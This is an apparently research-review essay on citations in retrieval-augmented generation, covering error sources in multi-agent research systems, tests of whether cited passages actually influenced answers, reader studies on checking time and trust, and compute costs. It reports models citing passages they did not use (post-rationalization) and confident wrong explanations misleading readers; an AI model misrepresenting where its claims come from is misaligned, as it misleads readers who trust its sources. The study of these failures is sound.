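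The scoring is stricter than in most citation benchmarks, so these figures probably understate how many claims have support. The scoring treats each sentence-link pair separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages fails even when it links to both. It would also fail under RARR's rule. A link at the end of a passage also counts for every unlinked sentence before it, including ones the model may not have meant to cite. Some of the decline with more searching may come from sentences that combine more pages rather than from more mistakes.

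Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors arise in three open research systems. In these systems, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Each time one agent passes information to another, a fact can change or lose its citation.

For 20 research questions, GPT-5 mini compared sentences from each part of the three systems with the text that part had received. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Searchers that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best-ranked system, the searcher also summarised all the results of a query together, and 62% of the sentences in those summaries contained mistakes. The rate for AI-Q's researcher was 71%.

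Most of those mistakes didn't reach the final report. Of the errors that did appear in AI-Q's reports, 85% began with the orchestrator. About 31% of these were hallucinations, statements that its inputs didn't fully support. In the rest, the orchestrator left out a citation, gave only some of the necessary ones, or relied on a note that had no citations.

Nearly three-fifths of the errors in the finished reports were citation mistakes that the orchestrator made in sentences that matched its notes. Searching the downloaded pages afterwards could probably repair many of these, but not the ones where an uncited note was itself wrong. To prevent the errors, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information. They also replaced the researcher's notes with snippets copied from the sources, which is a step towards evidence-first generation. Together, these changes raised citation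 recall by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7 points, without making the reports worse.

### Testing whether a model used the passage it cites

The accuracy scores above don't show where the model got its claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the claim and also influenced the model to make it. A model might instead answer from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that supports the answer, which they call post-rationalization. The citation is correct and looks the same as a faithful one.

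They tested for it by planting words in documents:

1. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software takes a cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens long, and adds it to the end of a passage that doesn't support the claim.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered passage among its sources.
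4. If the same phrase now cites the altered passage, the test counts the citation as post-rationalized.

In one example, the model had said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that text as a source for the answer.

| Where the researchers planted the phrase | How often the model cited the passage |
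|---|---|
| A passage from an unrelated question | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A relevant passage that the model hadn't cited | 57% (273 of 476) |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% (290 of 525) |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but that overstates the result. The 57% is the share of altered passages that Command R+ cited. The model can cite several passages for one phrase, and in the Carl Weathers example it kept its two original citations and added the Nixon text. The percentages also leave out cases where the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. With those cases included, the model cited 273 of 702 relevant passages, or 39%.

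A smaller model under stricter conditions gave much lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan (September 2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with Qwen2.5-7B (2024), which they told to give exactly one citation per sentence. They planted four words from each sentence in a retrieved passage that the sentence hadn't cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues had used, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on the other three datasets.

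In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among its sources.

They also checked how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words. For passages in the main test, this rate must be zero, because removing the words restores the original input, and the model, which always picks its most probable next token, repeats its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, they measured a rate of 0.2%.

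This control therefore doesn't explain the gap between 14% and 57%. A likelier reason is the limit of one citation per sentence, so the altered passage can be cited only in place of the original, not alongside it. The studies also used different models, prompts and rules for choosing the planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan counted cases where the words didn't reappear.

Khan and Bhuyan point out a weakness in both tests. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. The tests show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage that doesn't support the claim, but they don't show which passage it used for its original answer.

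Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was right. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was slightly worse on one dataset. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The rewards didn't depend on citations, so the training did not specifically encourage better ones.

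### Why the timing doesn't settle it

A citation produced with the answer may not show where the model got its information. The model picks the citation only after finishing the statement, and nothing makes it draw on the same passage for both. It can write the statement from memory and then find a passage to cite by searching for similar words.

A model that produces its own citations may still write its answer before adding them. With Cohere's template, Command R+ first predicts which documents to cite, then writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. Wallat and colleagues chose the model because they expected models that produce their own citations to be more faithful than post-hoc methods. They describe post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design, because a search run after the answer is written can't show how the model produced it.

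That is true of searching for supporting text but not of ContextCite, although both work after the answer is complete. Evidence-first systems that hide the rest of the source from the model offer a different safeguard, but the model can still take a claim from memory.

Many readers don't need citations to be faithful. Someone who only wants to know whether the Harnley footbridge carries 3,000 people a day can find out from sentence C, even if the model took the number from sentence D, which is about the council's hopes.

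Faithfulness matters more to a reader who doesn't open the citations and trusts the answer because its sources look reputable. If those sources had no influence on the answer, their reputation is little reason to trust its claims. Developers also need to know what the model used, because if it relied on D, it might get the next question wrong for the same reason.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should leave out the citation, or name its own memory as the source, when a claim didn't come from the documents. Ai2 Scholar QA does the latter with its "LLM Memory" label. But a reader who only wants support for a claim would still benefit from a correct citation, even if the model didn't use the cited passage. A post-hoc search could supply that passage, as long as the interface labels it as supporting evidence and not the origin of the claim.

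## What studies of readers show about time and errors

The reading-length formula assumes that every word takes the same effort to check and that readers notice when a citation doesn't fully support a claim. Researchers can test both assumptions by timing people as they check a mix of correct and incorrect answers. Attribute First cut checking time far less than citation length, which is one reason to doubt the first assumption.

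### Why reworded evidence takes longer to check

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared seven systems that differ in how freely they use their sources. They built five of them with GPT-4:

- The extractive version lists snippets from the sources, like a search engine.
- The quoted version joins word-for-word quotations with as few words of its own as possible.
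- The paraphrased version rewords the quotations without adding or dropping any information.
- The entailed version can also shorten, combine and draw conclusions, but claims nothing that the quotations don't support.
- The abstractive version can add claims that have no source.

In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered from memory, and then Google's Vertex service looked for citations. The seventh was Google's Gemini as of August and September 2024.

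The 480 questions included real Google searches, requests for a simple explanation, questions that need several steps, and medical questions. Thirty-one crowdworkers went through the answers one sentence at a time, judging whether the cited sources supported everything in the sentence. They saw each source with the cited words highlighted, and a timer recorded how long they took. Some people read faster than others, so Worledge and colleagues divided each person's times by that person's average for quoted sentences. Someone who averages 20 seconds on quoted sentences and takes 30 seconds on a paraphrased one gets a score of 1.5.

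Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones. Checking times generally rose as the answers became freer, and GPT-4's answers from memory took three times as long to check as quoted ones. The last column of this table is calculated from the paper's counts of failures.

| System | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Cited sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
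| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 97% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 92% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 88% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 85% |
| GPT-4 from memory, cited afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 70% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 56% |

The amount of evidence has little to do with the difference between quoted and paraphrased sentences. Quotations averaged 14.5 words, and paraphrased sentences came with only about two more words of cited text. But a paraphrase takes more work to check. A quotation can mislead only if it is out of context, so the reader just has to look at the text around it. With a paraphrase, the reader must also decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. For example, the answer might say that the Harnley footbridge "carries" 3,000 people a day when the article says that counters on the deck "record" them. Checking "The footbridge was closed for about two years" takes still more work,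 because the reader has to find two dates and subtract one from the other.

Part of the advantage of quotations comes from the instructions, which told the crowdworkers they could trust every quotation to match its source exactly. Readers of a real product can skip checking quotations against their sources only if software has already done it.

Readers took at least as long to check a whole entailed answer as a whole quoted one, even though the entailed answers were little more than half the length.

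The threefold difference is harder to interpret. GPT-4's answers from memory had 2.6 times as many citations per cited sentence as the quoted answers, which could explain most of the extra time. Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, though, and its sentences still took longer to check than those of any version built for the study. Its citations were also the least reliable, and readers generally took longer over sentences without full support. (Worledge and colleagues found that times also rose with rewording among the fully supported sentences, so failed citations don't explain the whole pattern.)

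Many of the failed citations looked relevant. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that plain English makes information easy for a wide audience to understand. The search then cited a style guide from the International Organization for Standardization, which says that the organization's own documents should be easy to understand. A reader has to read through the passage to find out that it isn't about plain English. About two-thirds of this system's irrelevant citations shared keywords with the sentence they were meant to support.

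This isn't a fair test of post-hoc localization in general, because GPT-4 wrote its answers without seeing any documents. A model that has read the documents makes claims that are easier to find in them. The times for the two commercial systems also come from a second round a month later, with only 14 of the original crowdworkers.

Readers found the freer answers more useful. They rated usefulness from 1 to 3, and Worledge and colleagues report an increase of as much as 200% from the snippets to GPT-4's answers from memory. On that scale, a 200% increase is possible only if every list of snippets scored 1 and every answer from memory scored 3. Worledge and colleagues may have rescaled the ratings, or the average may have risen to 200% of its starting value. Much of the gain came with the entailed version, in which 88% of cited sentences were fully supported. Gemini's answers were about as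 useful as the entailed ones, but only 15% of their sentences were fully supported, mainly because many had no citation.

### Highlights that save time

If readers spend much of their time finding and matching the evidence, pointing to it should help even when the text stays the same length. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoT* with highlighted chain of thought. The model first repeats the question with the key facts marked, then writes out its reasoning and marks where it uses each fact. The interface displays the marks as coloured highlights. These link the answer to the question, or to a passage included in the question, rather than to retrieved documents.

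Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers were right, with at most two minutes per answer. The questions were arithmetic problems and questions about a short passage, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
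| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut the time by 24%, but students who saw them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so part of the effect is that they were more willing to accept any answer. But they were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 51 points without highlights.

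The 6-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, because students varied so much. If the two groups were about the same size, that gain is smaller than its standard error, while the 17-point loss on wrong answers is more than twice its own.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still improve accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. On these figures, that holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, readers would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of checking when most answers are right. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 would be wrong, and readers would accept about 45 of those with highlights and 28 without.

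An earlier study, *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), found a similar saving in time with no loss of accuracy. GPT-4 wrote summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics. The study's system, SymGen, puts a reference to a table cell wherever a value belongs, and software fills in the value. In the version that readers used, GPT-4 first wrote an ordinary summary and then rewrote it with the references. Readers could hover over a number to see which cell it came from.

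Sixty people each checked four summaries, two of them with these links. The researchers put one wrong number in some summaries by replacing a reference to one cell with a reference to another that had a nearly equal value. With the links, people took 20% less time, found the task 14% easier and felt 5% more confident, but they were no more or less likely to find the error.

SymGen may have done no harm because its links show where a number really came from, even if it's the wrong place. A reader who hovers over a wrong points total might see that it belongs to another player. The highlights in the other study show only which facts the model marked as used, and a model can mark the right facts and still reason badly from them. SymGen's readers also had a simpler task, because finding a wrong number in a table is easier than finding a flaw in an argument.

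### Fast answers that mislead

An experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how little average accuracy can reveal about these risks. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were false. Some crowdworkers saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each. Others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) generated from the same paragraphs, stating whether the claim was true.

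With the paragraphs, people took 2.53 minutes per claim and were right 73% of the time. With the explanation, they took 1.01 minutes and were right 74% of the time. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. On these averages, the explanation looks clearly better, since it saves a minute and a half at no cost. But ChatGPT was right about only 78% of the claims, and its mistakes made a large difference:

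| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten paragraphs and a cited explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no evidence. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious and looked harder.

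The last row is closest to a chatbot answer with citations, because the explanation cited the paragraphs beside it. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently looked at the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be chance, but the results show no sign that adding a cited explanation helped people catch ChatGPT's mistakes.

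Even the people with only paragraphs must have skimmed, helped by an interface that highlighted keywords. They covered ten paragraphs, or about 1,900 words, in 2.53 minutes. That is about 740 words a minute, which is too fast for careful reading. The formula would count all 1,900 words as read, so it can greatly overstate the work of checking a long citation.

ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, so readers today would see fewer wrong explanations. But a better model's wrong explanations may also be more convincing, and this experiment can't show how readers would handle those.

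### When the model being checked chooses the evidence

A short citation resembles ChatGPT's explanation in one way. The model has decided what the reader sees, and if it has misunderstood the source, its choice of evidence can contain the same mistake. Suppose that a model takes the figure of 3,000 from sentence D, which says what the council had hoped for. It could cite this span:

> "the Harnley footbridge would carry about 3,000 people a day"

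The quotation is genuine and matches the claim almost exactly, but it omits the only words that show it doesn't support the claim, "The council had hoped that". A reader who sees only the quotation will probably accept the claim within seconds, and a study that measured only time would count this as a success.

Worledge and colleagues found answers that quoted sources out of context. One answer quoted a statement about the right to property in India, but in the source the statement was one of the options in a multiple-choice question. Another described how lithium metal is extracted, then quoted a sentence saying that "These uses" consume more than three-quarters of the lithium produced. The phrase seemed to refer to extraction, but in the source it referred to products such as ceramics, greases and batteries.

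In the quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found only three irrelevant citations among the 1,383 they sampled, all because the quotation was out of context. But crowdworkers saw each quotation inside a snippet of about 1,000 characters, so they could have missed a qualification further away. Unlike most readers, they were also trained to look for this problem.

None of these experiments compared a short quotation with the same quotation in its paragraph, so the danger for ordinary readers is an inference. A study by Si and colleagues offers some support for it. People often said they believed ChatGPT because its explanation quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. When people caught a wrong explanation, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. People who could also see the paragraphs relied mostly on those. Readers who see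 only a selected span have neither clue, because the span is too short to contradict itself and the surrounding text is hidden.

Cutting the quoted spans at sentence boundaries would have added five words and exposed the mistake about the footbridge. It wouldn't have helped with the multiple-choice question, where the reader has to see the rest of the page. A link that opens the source at the quotation would help there, if the reader follows it.

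Another option is to look for evidence against the claim as well. When Si and colleagues showed readers ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT had got wrong. But it fell from 87% to 73% on claims ChatGPT had got right, because ChatGPT could also generate convincing arguments for the wrong side. Real passages against the claim might do less harm than invented arguments, since a source that supports a claim usually contains nothing against it. Students rarely made wrong decisions in the evidence-ranking study, where the ranking could include such passages.

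### Citations that nobody opens

These experiments required participants to check claims, but most users don't check them, as the very low click rates on Google's AI Overviews show. For those users, a citation works mainly as a sign that the answer is reliable.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one, or five. Some people got citations to web pages that matched the answer, while others got random pages found for someone else's question.

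People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. Hovering over a citation number, which showed the page's address, counted as checking even if the person never read the page.

Answers that people checked got lower ratings. Seeing the address may have reduced people's trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted. When people checked random citations, the answers averaged 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. An irrelevant citation therefore seems to lose its effect once someone looks at it, though Ding and colleagues had few such answers to compare.

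In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found that reference links raised people's trust in AI search answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links raised both by the same amount as valid ones. They showed answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, to 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults.

References raised trust significantly on only three of the nine topics, and more for people with less education. They also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer, so they encouraged some checking. But people who trusted the answers more spent less time on them. Li and Aral also tested highlights that showed how certain the AI was. These lowered trust, even when some of them marked text with high certainty. Readers may take any such highlight as a warning, so a product that highlights well-supported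 claims could lower trust in its answers.

Satisfaction is no better guide to citation quality. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study rarely opened references and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. They did so even for systems with poor references, such as Qwen, whose references were the least accurate among the nine systems.

More detailed evidence can make readers more cautious without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks unsupported claims in the answer and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used both this interface and one with ordinary source citations to question a model about papers and then edit text the model had written.

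Researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text as with ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured this by counting how many characters the researchers changed. The researchers liked the idea of seeing each claim's evidence, but they found the interface cluttered and had limited time. It showed everything at once, including evidence for claims they may never have doubted. Locating evidence only for the claims a reader selects would avoid that clutter, but it wouldn't warn readers about an unsupported claim they didn't think to select.

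### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared how well people check the same claims using citations made during generation and citations of equal length added afterwards. Worledge and colleagues come closest, but their post-hoc system wrote different answers and gave more citations per sentence. The Attribute First experiment compared choosing evidence first with citing while writing, but one system cited spans and the other cited whole documents. The highlighting study gave both groups the same text, but all the links came from the same method.

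A direct test would start with a fixed set of answers that a model wrote with citations. A separate step would then find new citations for the same sentences, with the same number of snippets and about as many words. Because people remember claims they have already checked, each reader would see each claim only once, half of them with one kind of citation and half with the other. A second group would see the reverse. The researchers would have to report separately how long readers took, how many errors they accepted and how many correct claims they rejected.

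Such a study would also need about 350 judgements of wrong claims for each kind of citation to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of them that readers accept. It would need more if readers differ as much as the students did. The highlighting study had roughly 160 such judgements for each group.

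## The extra compute each approach needs

Better citations may take more compute. A model can process the text it is given (input tokens) in parallel, so each token takes little time, but a long source has a lot of them. It generates its answer (output tokens) one token at a time, so each takes longer, and providers usually charge several times more per output token. Every additional call to the model may require processing the source again. The reader may also have to wait longer for the answer or its citations. Training takes a lot of compute, but a developer does it only once.

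### An illustrative answer

All the figures in this table are estimates for a model that answers from a 20,000-token source of about 540 sentences. The answer has ten statements and 400 tokens, and each statement needs about 75 tokens of evidence, or two sentences. We assume an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so the answer without citations costs as much as 22,000 input tokens (20,000 + 5 × 400). The figures leave out the instructions in the prompts.

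| Method | Extra calls | Extra input tokens | Extra output tokens | Extra cost (plain answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered sentences, cited while writing | 0 | 2,200 | 200 | 0.15 |
| Verbatim quotations while writing | 0 | 0 | 750 | 0.17 |
| Evidence first, writer sees only the spans | 11 | 3,300 | 800 | 0.33 |
| One post-hoc prompt | 1 | 22,600 | 150 | 1.1 |
| Evidence first, merged steps | 1 | 20,750 | 1,150 | 1.2 |
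| Evidence first, source shown for every sentence | 11 | 223,000 | 800 | 10 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 32 | 333,000 | 0 | 15 |
| SelfCite's best-of-N | 96 | 1,090,000 | 1,200 | 50 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 256 | 2,660,000 | 0 | 121 |

Citing during generation needs the least extra compute. The numbered format adds a tag of about four tokens to every source sentence, and about 20 tokens of pointers and markers to every statement. Verbatim quotation needs about the same compute but nearly triples the output, from 400 tokens to 1,150, so the answer takes much longer to finish. Prices may not reflect these differences in compute. When Anthropic launched its citation feature in January 2025, it said developers would not pay for the output tokens of quoted text, though the feature could add input tokens.

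The extra compute for evidence-first generation depends mostly on how much text each call includes. If each call includes only the spans for one sentence and the answer so far, the model has little extra to read. Slobodkin and colleagues instead highlight the spans within the source documents, so a separate call for every sentence could mean reading the source ten more times. The true figure would be lower because they cut each document off after its last highlighted span. Some later systems hide the rest of the source to keep uncited details out of the answer, which also takes much less compute.

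A post-hoc prompt takes about as much compute as generating the answer because the model reads the whole source again. This assumes that one prompt covers all ten statements, since with a separate prompt for each, the model would read the source ten times. It also assumes that the model returns only statement and sentence numbers. If it had to write out the answer again with citations added, as GLM-4 did for Zhang and colleagues, it would output about 450 more tokens.

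#### How many passes ablation needs

ContextCite generates no extra text, but the model has to process about half the source in every ablation. The total compute depends on whether the ten statements can share these ablations, since separate ablations for each statement would make it about ten times higher. Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't discuss sharing directly, but their definitions allow it, because they score a statement by its probability given the altered source and the earlier part of the answer. A single pass over the altered source and the full answer gives the probability of every answer token, and so of all ten statements. Fitting a separate linear model for each statement then takes very little compute.

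SelfCite's best-of-N selection can't share passes this way because each one removes the sentences of a particular candidate citation. Chuang and colleagues found an average of 4.8 distinct citations among the ten candidates for each statement, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Each distinct citation needs two scoring passes, one with only the cited text and one with everything else, so ten statements need about 96 passes, half of which process almost the entire source.

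Chuang and colleagues describe reranking candidates as more efficient than ContextCite, which estimates the importance of every sentence from scratch. In this example, best-of-N reranking uses less compute than ContextCite with 256 ablations but more than ContextCite with 32. The compute for best-of-N grows with the number of statements, while ContextCite's hardly changes, so best-of-N would match 32 ablations only for an answer of about three statements.

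### What evidence-first generation cost in practice

Slobodkin and colleagues measured the tokens and time their systems used with Gemini Pro (2023). The totals here cover all the steps of each method, and the input tokens include the worked examples in the prompts.

| Task | Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | No citations | 6,879 | 177 | 7.0 |
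| | ALCE | 7,341 | 193 | 9.2 |
| | Attribute First, merged | 17,152 | 1,029 | 50.2 |
| | Attribute First, three steps | 30,307 | 695 | 43.9 |
| Question answering | No citations | 10,727 | 91 | 6.1 |
| | ALCE | 8,476 | 95 | 6.7 |
| | Attribute First, merged | 13,689 | 269 | 9.6 |
| | Attribute First, three steps | 16,997 | 196 | 17.8 |

(ALCE's prompt for question answering is shorter than the plain one because it has two worked examples instead of three.)

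Hirsch and colleagues say that Attribute First makes prompts 90% longer. This matches the average for the merged variant, whose input grew by 149% for summaries but only 28% for question answering. For question answering, the second call was short because it had only one worked example and left out everything after the last highlighted span in each document.

Generating output took more time than processing input. For summaries, the three-step version processed 13,000 more input tokens than the merged version but finished six seconds sooner, probably because it generated 334 fewer output tokens. The step of copying out the spans took 33 seconds by itself, and the reader can't see any of the summary until it is done. The merged version also drafts every sentence before it starts the final text, so its reader waits even longer for the first word.

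Inefficient software can also add to the delay. The small PRIMERA model took 68.8 seconds to copy 456 tokens of spans for a summary, but only 1.7 seconds to write a 283-token summary without citations. Slobodkin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the likely cause is the constrained decoding that the model used while copying. A more efficient implementation could probably avoid most of the delay.

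### Is post-hoc citation slower?

Zhang and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods make users wait longer because the process has more steps. The results of Saxena and colleagues appear to contradict this. Across all the methods and datasets they timed, post-hoc citation averaged 5.4 seconds per question or claim, compared with 6.3 seconds for citing while writing. Nearly all of these runs used Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the averages in seconds for the plain retrieval methods and the more elaborate ones. (It leaves out the bare prompts, because the post-hoc one also asks for the answer and its citations together.)

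| Dataset | With retrieval, while writing | With retrieval, afterwards | CoT Citation (while writing) | CEG (afterwards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 6.5 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | 5.5 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 9.7 |
| REASONS | 4.1 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| FEVER | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

This result comes from CoT Citation, which reasons step by step before it answers. Without it, the average time for citing while writing falls from 6.3 to 4.0 seconds. Comparing the two retrieval methods is fairer, and post-hoc citation was the slower of them on three of the four datasets. It was slightly faster on FEVER, where it only had to cite a finished claim.

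Two details make the post-hoc times hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues don't say whether these times include writing the draft answer. CEG also took less time on ALCE than the simpler retrieval method, even though it works in several rounds. The results show that post-hoc citation isn't always slower, but they reflect the particular methods more than when the model cites.

With post-hoc citation, readers can also start reading before the whole process finishes, because the interface can show the answer as soon as the model writes it and add the citations a few seconds later. In the illustrative example, this approach adds no tokens before the first word of the answer. With evidence-first generation, the model has to write at least 750 tokens of spans first, which would take at least 7.5 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

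### Reusing what the model has already read

When a model processes a prompt, the internal values it computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can therefore store these values and reuse them for any later prompt that starts with exactly the same text. Providers that offer this, called prompt caching, usually charge much less for the reused part.

Suppose that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them is free. If the model wrote the illustrative answer from a source with numbered sentences, the post-hoc prompt can start with that same numbered source. The total extra cost, including the tags, is then

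2,200 + 0.1 × 22,200 + 400 + 5 × 150 = 5,570

or about 0.25 times the cost of the plain answer, instead of 1.1 times. The source has to come first in both prompts, with the instructions and the answer after it.

Caching helps the other methods less. Attribute First puts highlight markers inside the documents, so the cached values can't be reused after the first marker. Listing the highlighted spans after an unchanged source would avoid this, though the model might then follow them less reliably. SelfCite can reuse the cache up to the first cited sentence, which is on average a third of the way through the source if the evidence is two sentences in random places. ContextCite removes each sentence with a probability of one half, so the first gap usually comes within a sentence or two and caching saves almost nothing.

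### Smaller models and narrower searches

Finding support for a finished statement is easier than writing the answer, so a model that uses less compute may be able to do it. A search can also reduce how much the model reads. The first citing step of LongCite's pipeline gives the model about 40 chunks of 128 tokens each, so for the illustrative answer it would read about 5,500 tokens instead of 22,600. Further calls then pick sentences from the cited chunks, but these calls are short and can run in parallel.

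The same idea applies to ablation. The most direct version removes one sentence at a time and measures the effect, which for 540 sentences would take 540 passes and 11 million tokens. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes several ways to approximate the result:

- Hierarchical attribution removes larger blocks first, then tests single sentences only in the blocks that matter. With 54 blocks of ten sentences, testing every block and then the sentences in the best four would take 94 passes.
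- A smaller proxy model can run the passes in place of the one that wrote the answer.
- The proxy can also just discard unimportant text, which leaves the larger model fewer sentences to test.

In *AttriBoT*'s experiments, each shortcut gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than existing methods, but smaller proxy models were less faithful to the large model. This matters more for finding out which text the large model used than for finding a passage that supports the claim.

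### Paying once for training

Training can replace much of the work that other methods repeat for every answer. AT2, which predicts the effects of ablation from attention weights, takes as many passes to train as ContextCite with 32 ablations takes to process 2,000 answers of similar length. AT2 would therefore start to save compute overall after roughly that many answers.

Preference training also lets SelfCite replace best-of-N selection with a single pass. Chuang and colleagues ran this training on eight A100 GPUs. In the illustrative example, the single pass would reduce the extra compute from 50 times that of the plain answer to about 0.15 times, but the trained model's longer citations give readers more text to check.

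Teaching a model to cite takes extra training. Zhang and colleagues trained each LongCite model on 32 H800 GPUs for 18 hours, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the compute GLM-4 used to write 44,600 examples. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, the trained LongCite-8B took 3.2 seconds per question on LongBench-Cite, less than any other method they timed on that benchmark.

### When to wait for the reader's question

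On-demand localization costs nothing until a reader asks about a fact. If citing the whole answer in advance costs A, one query costs Q, and the answer has n facts, then citing in advance becomes cheaper when readers ask about more than this share of the facts:

A / (Q × n)

At 2.6 facts per sentence, the average in LAQuer, the illustrative answer has 26 facts. For each query, a first call rewrites the selected words so that they stand alone, and a second searches the source. Together they read about 20,470 tokens and write 80, which costs as much as 20,870 input tokens. The post-hoc prompt for the whole answer costs 23,350, so the break-even share is

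23,350 / (20,870 × 26) = 4.3%

or slightly more than one query per answer. Caching and cheaper ways of citing in advance can change this:

| How the system cites in advance | How it answers a query | Break-even queries per answer | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc prompt, no caching | No caching | 1.1 | 4% |
| Post-hoc prompt, cached source | Cached source | 1.9 | 7% |
| Post-hoc prompt, cached source | Cache has expired | 0.27 | 1% |
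| Numbered sentences while writing | No caching | 0.15 | 0.6% |

Stored values usually expire after minutes or hours. A post-hoc pass can use them if it runs right after the answer, but they may have expired by the time a reader asks for support. If the model can cite well as it writes, waiting for readers to ask saves money only when they make fewer than one query for every six or seven answers.

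Queries may well be that rare, since only 1% of visits to pages with Google's AI Overviews led to a click on a cited source. But the break-even point counts queries from everyone who reads the same answer. At that rate, an answer shown to a thousand people would get about ten queries, though a private answer may never get one. The system should therefore at least store each result for the next reader.

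Another option is to wait until a reader first asks for a citation, then cite the whole answer in one post-hoc pass. This never takes more compute than running the same pass in advance, unless the cache has expired, and it takes none if no one asks. The first reader to ask waits slightly longer. ContextCite suits this approach especially well because its ablations take almost the same compute for one statement as for all ten.

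If the system generated the answer evidence-first, later queries are much cheaper because they only search the spans that the answer already cites. With GPT-4o, Hirsch and colleagues measured these average prompt lengths for one query:

| Task | Answer without citations | Attribute First answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 25,675 characters | 2,843 characters |
| Question answering | 58,300 characters | 3,025 characters |

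The prompts were therefore 9 and 19 times shorter. At about four characters per token, each query uses roughly 5,700 fewer input tokens for a summary and 13,800 fewer for a question. In the measurements by Slobodkin and colleagues, the merged variant used about 10,300 more input tokens than plain generation for a summary and 3,000 more for a question. Two queries would offset the extra input for a summary, and one would offset it for a question. With output tokens priced at five times input tokens, a summary would need a third query to offset its extra output. Caching would reduce the savings per query.

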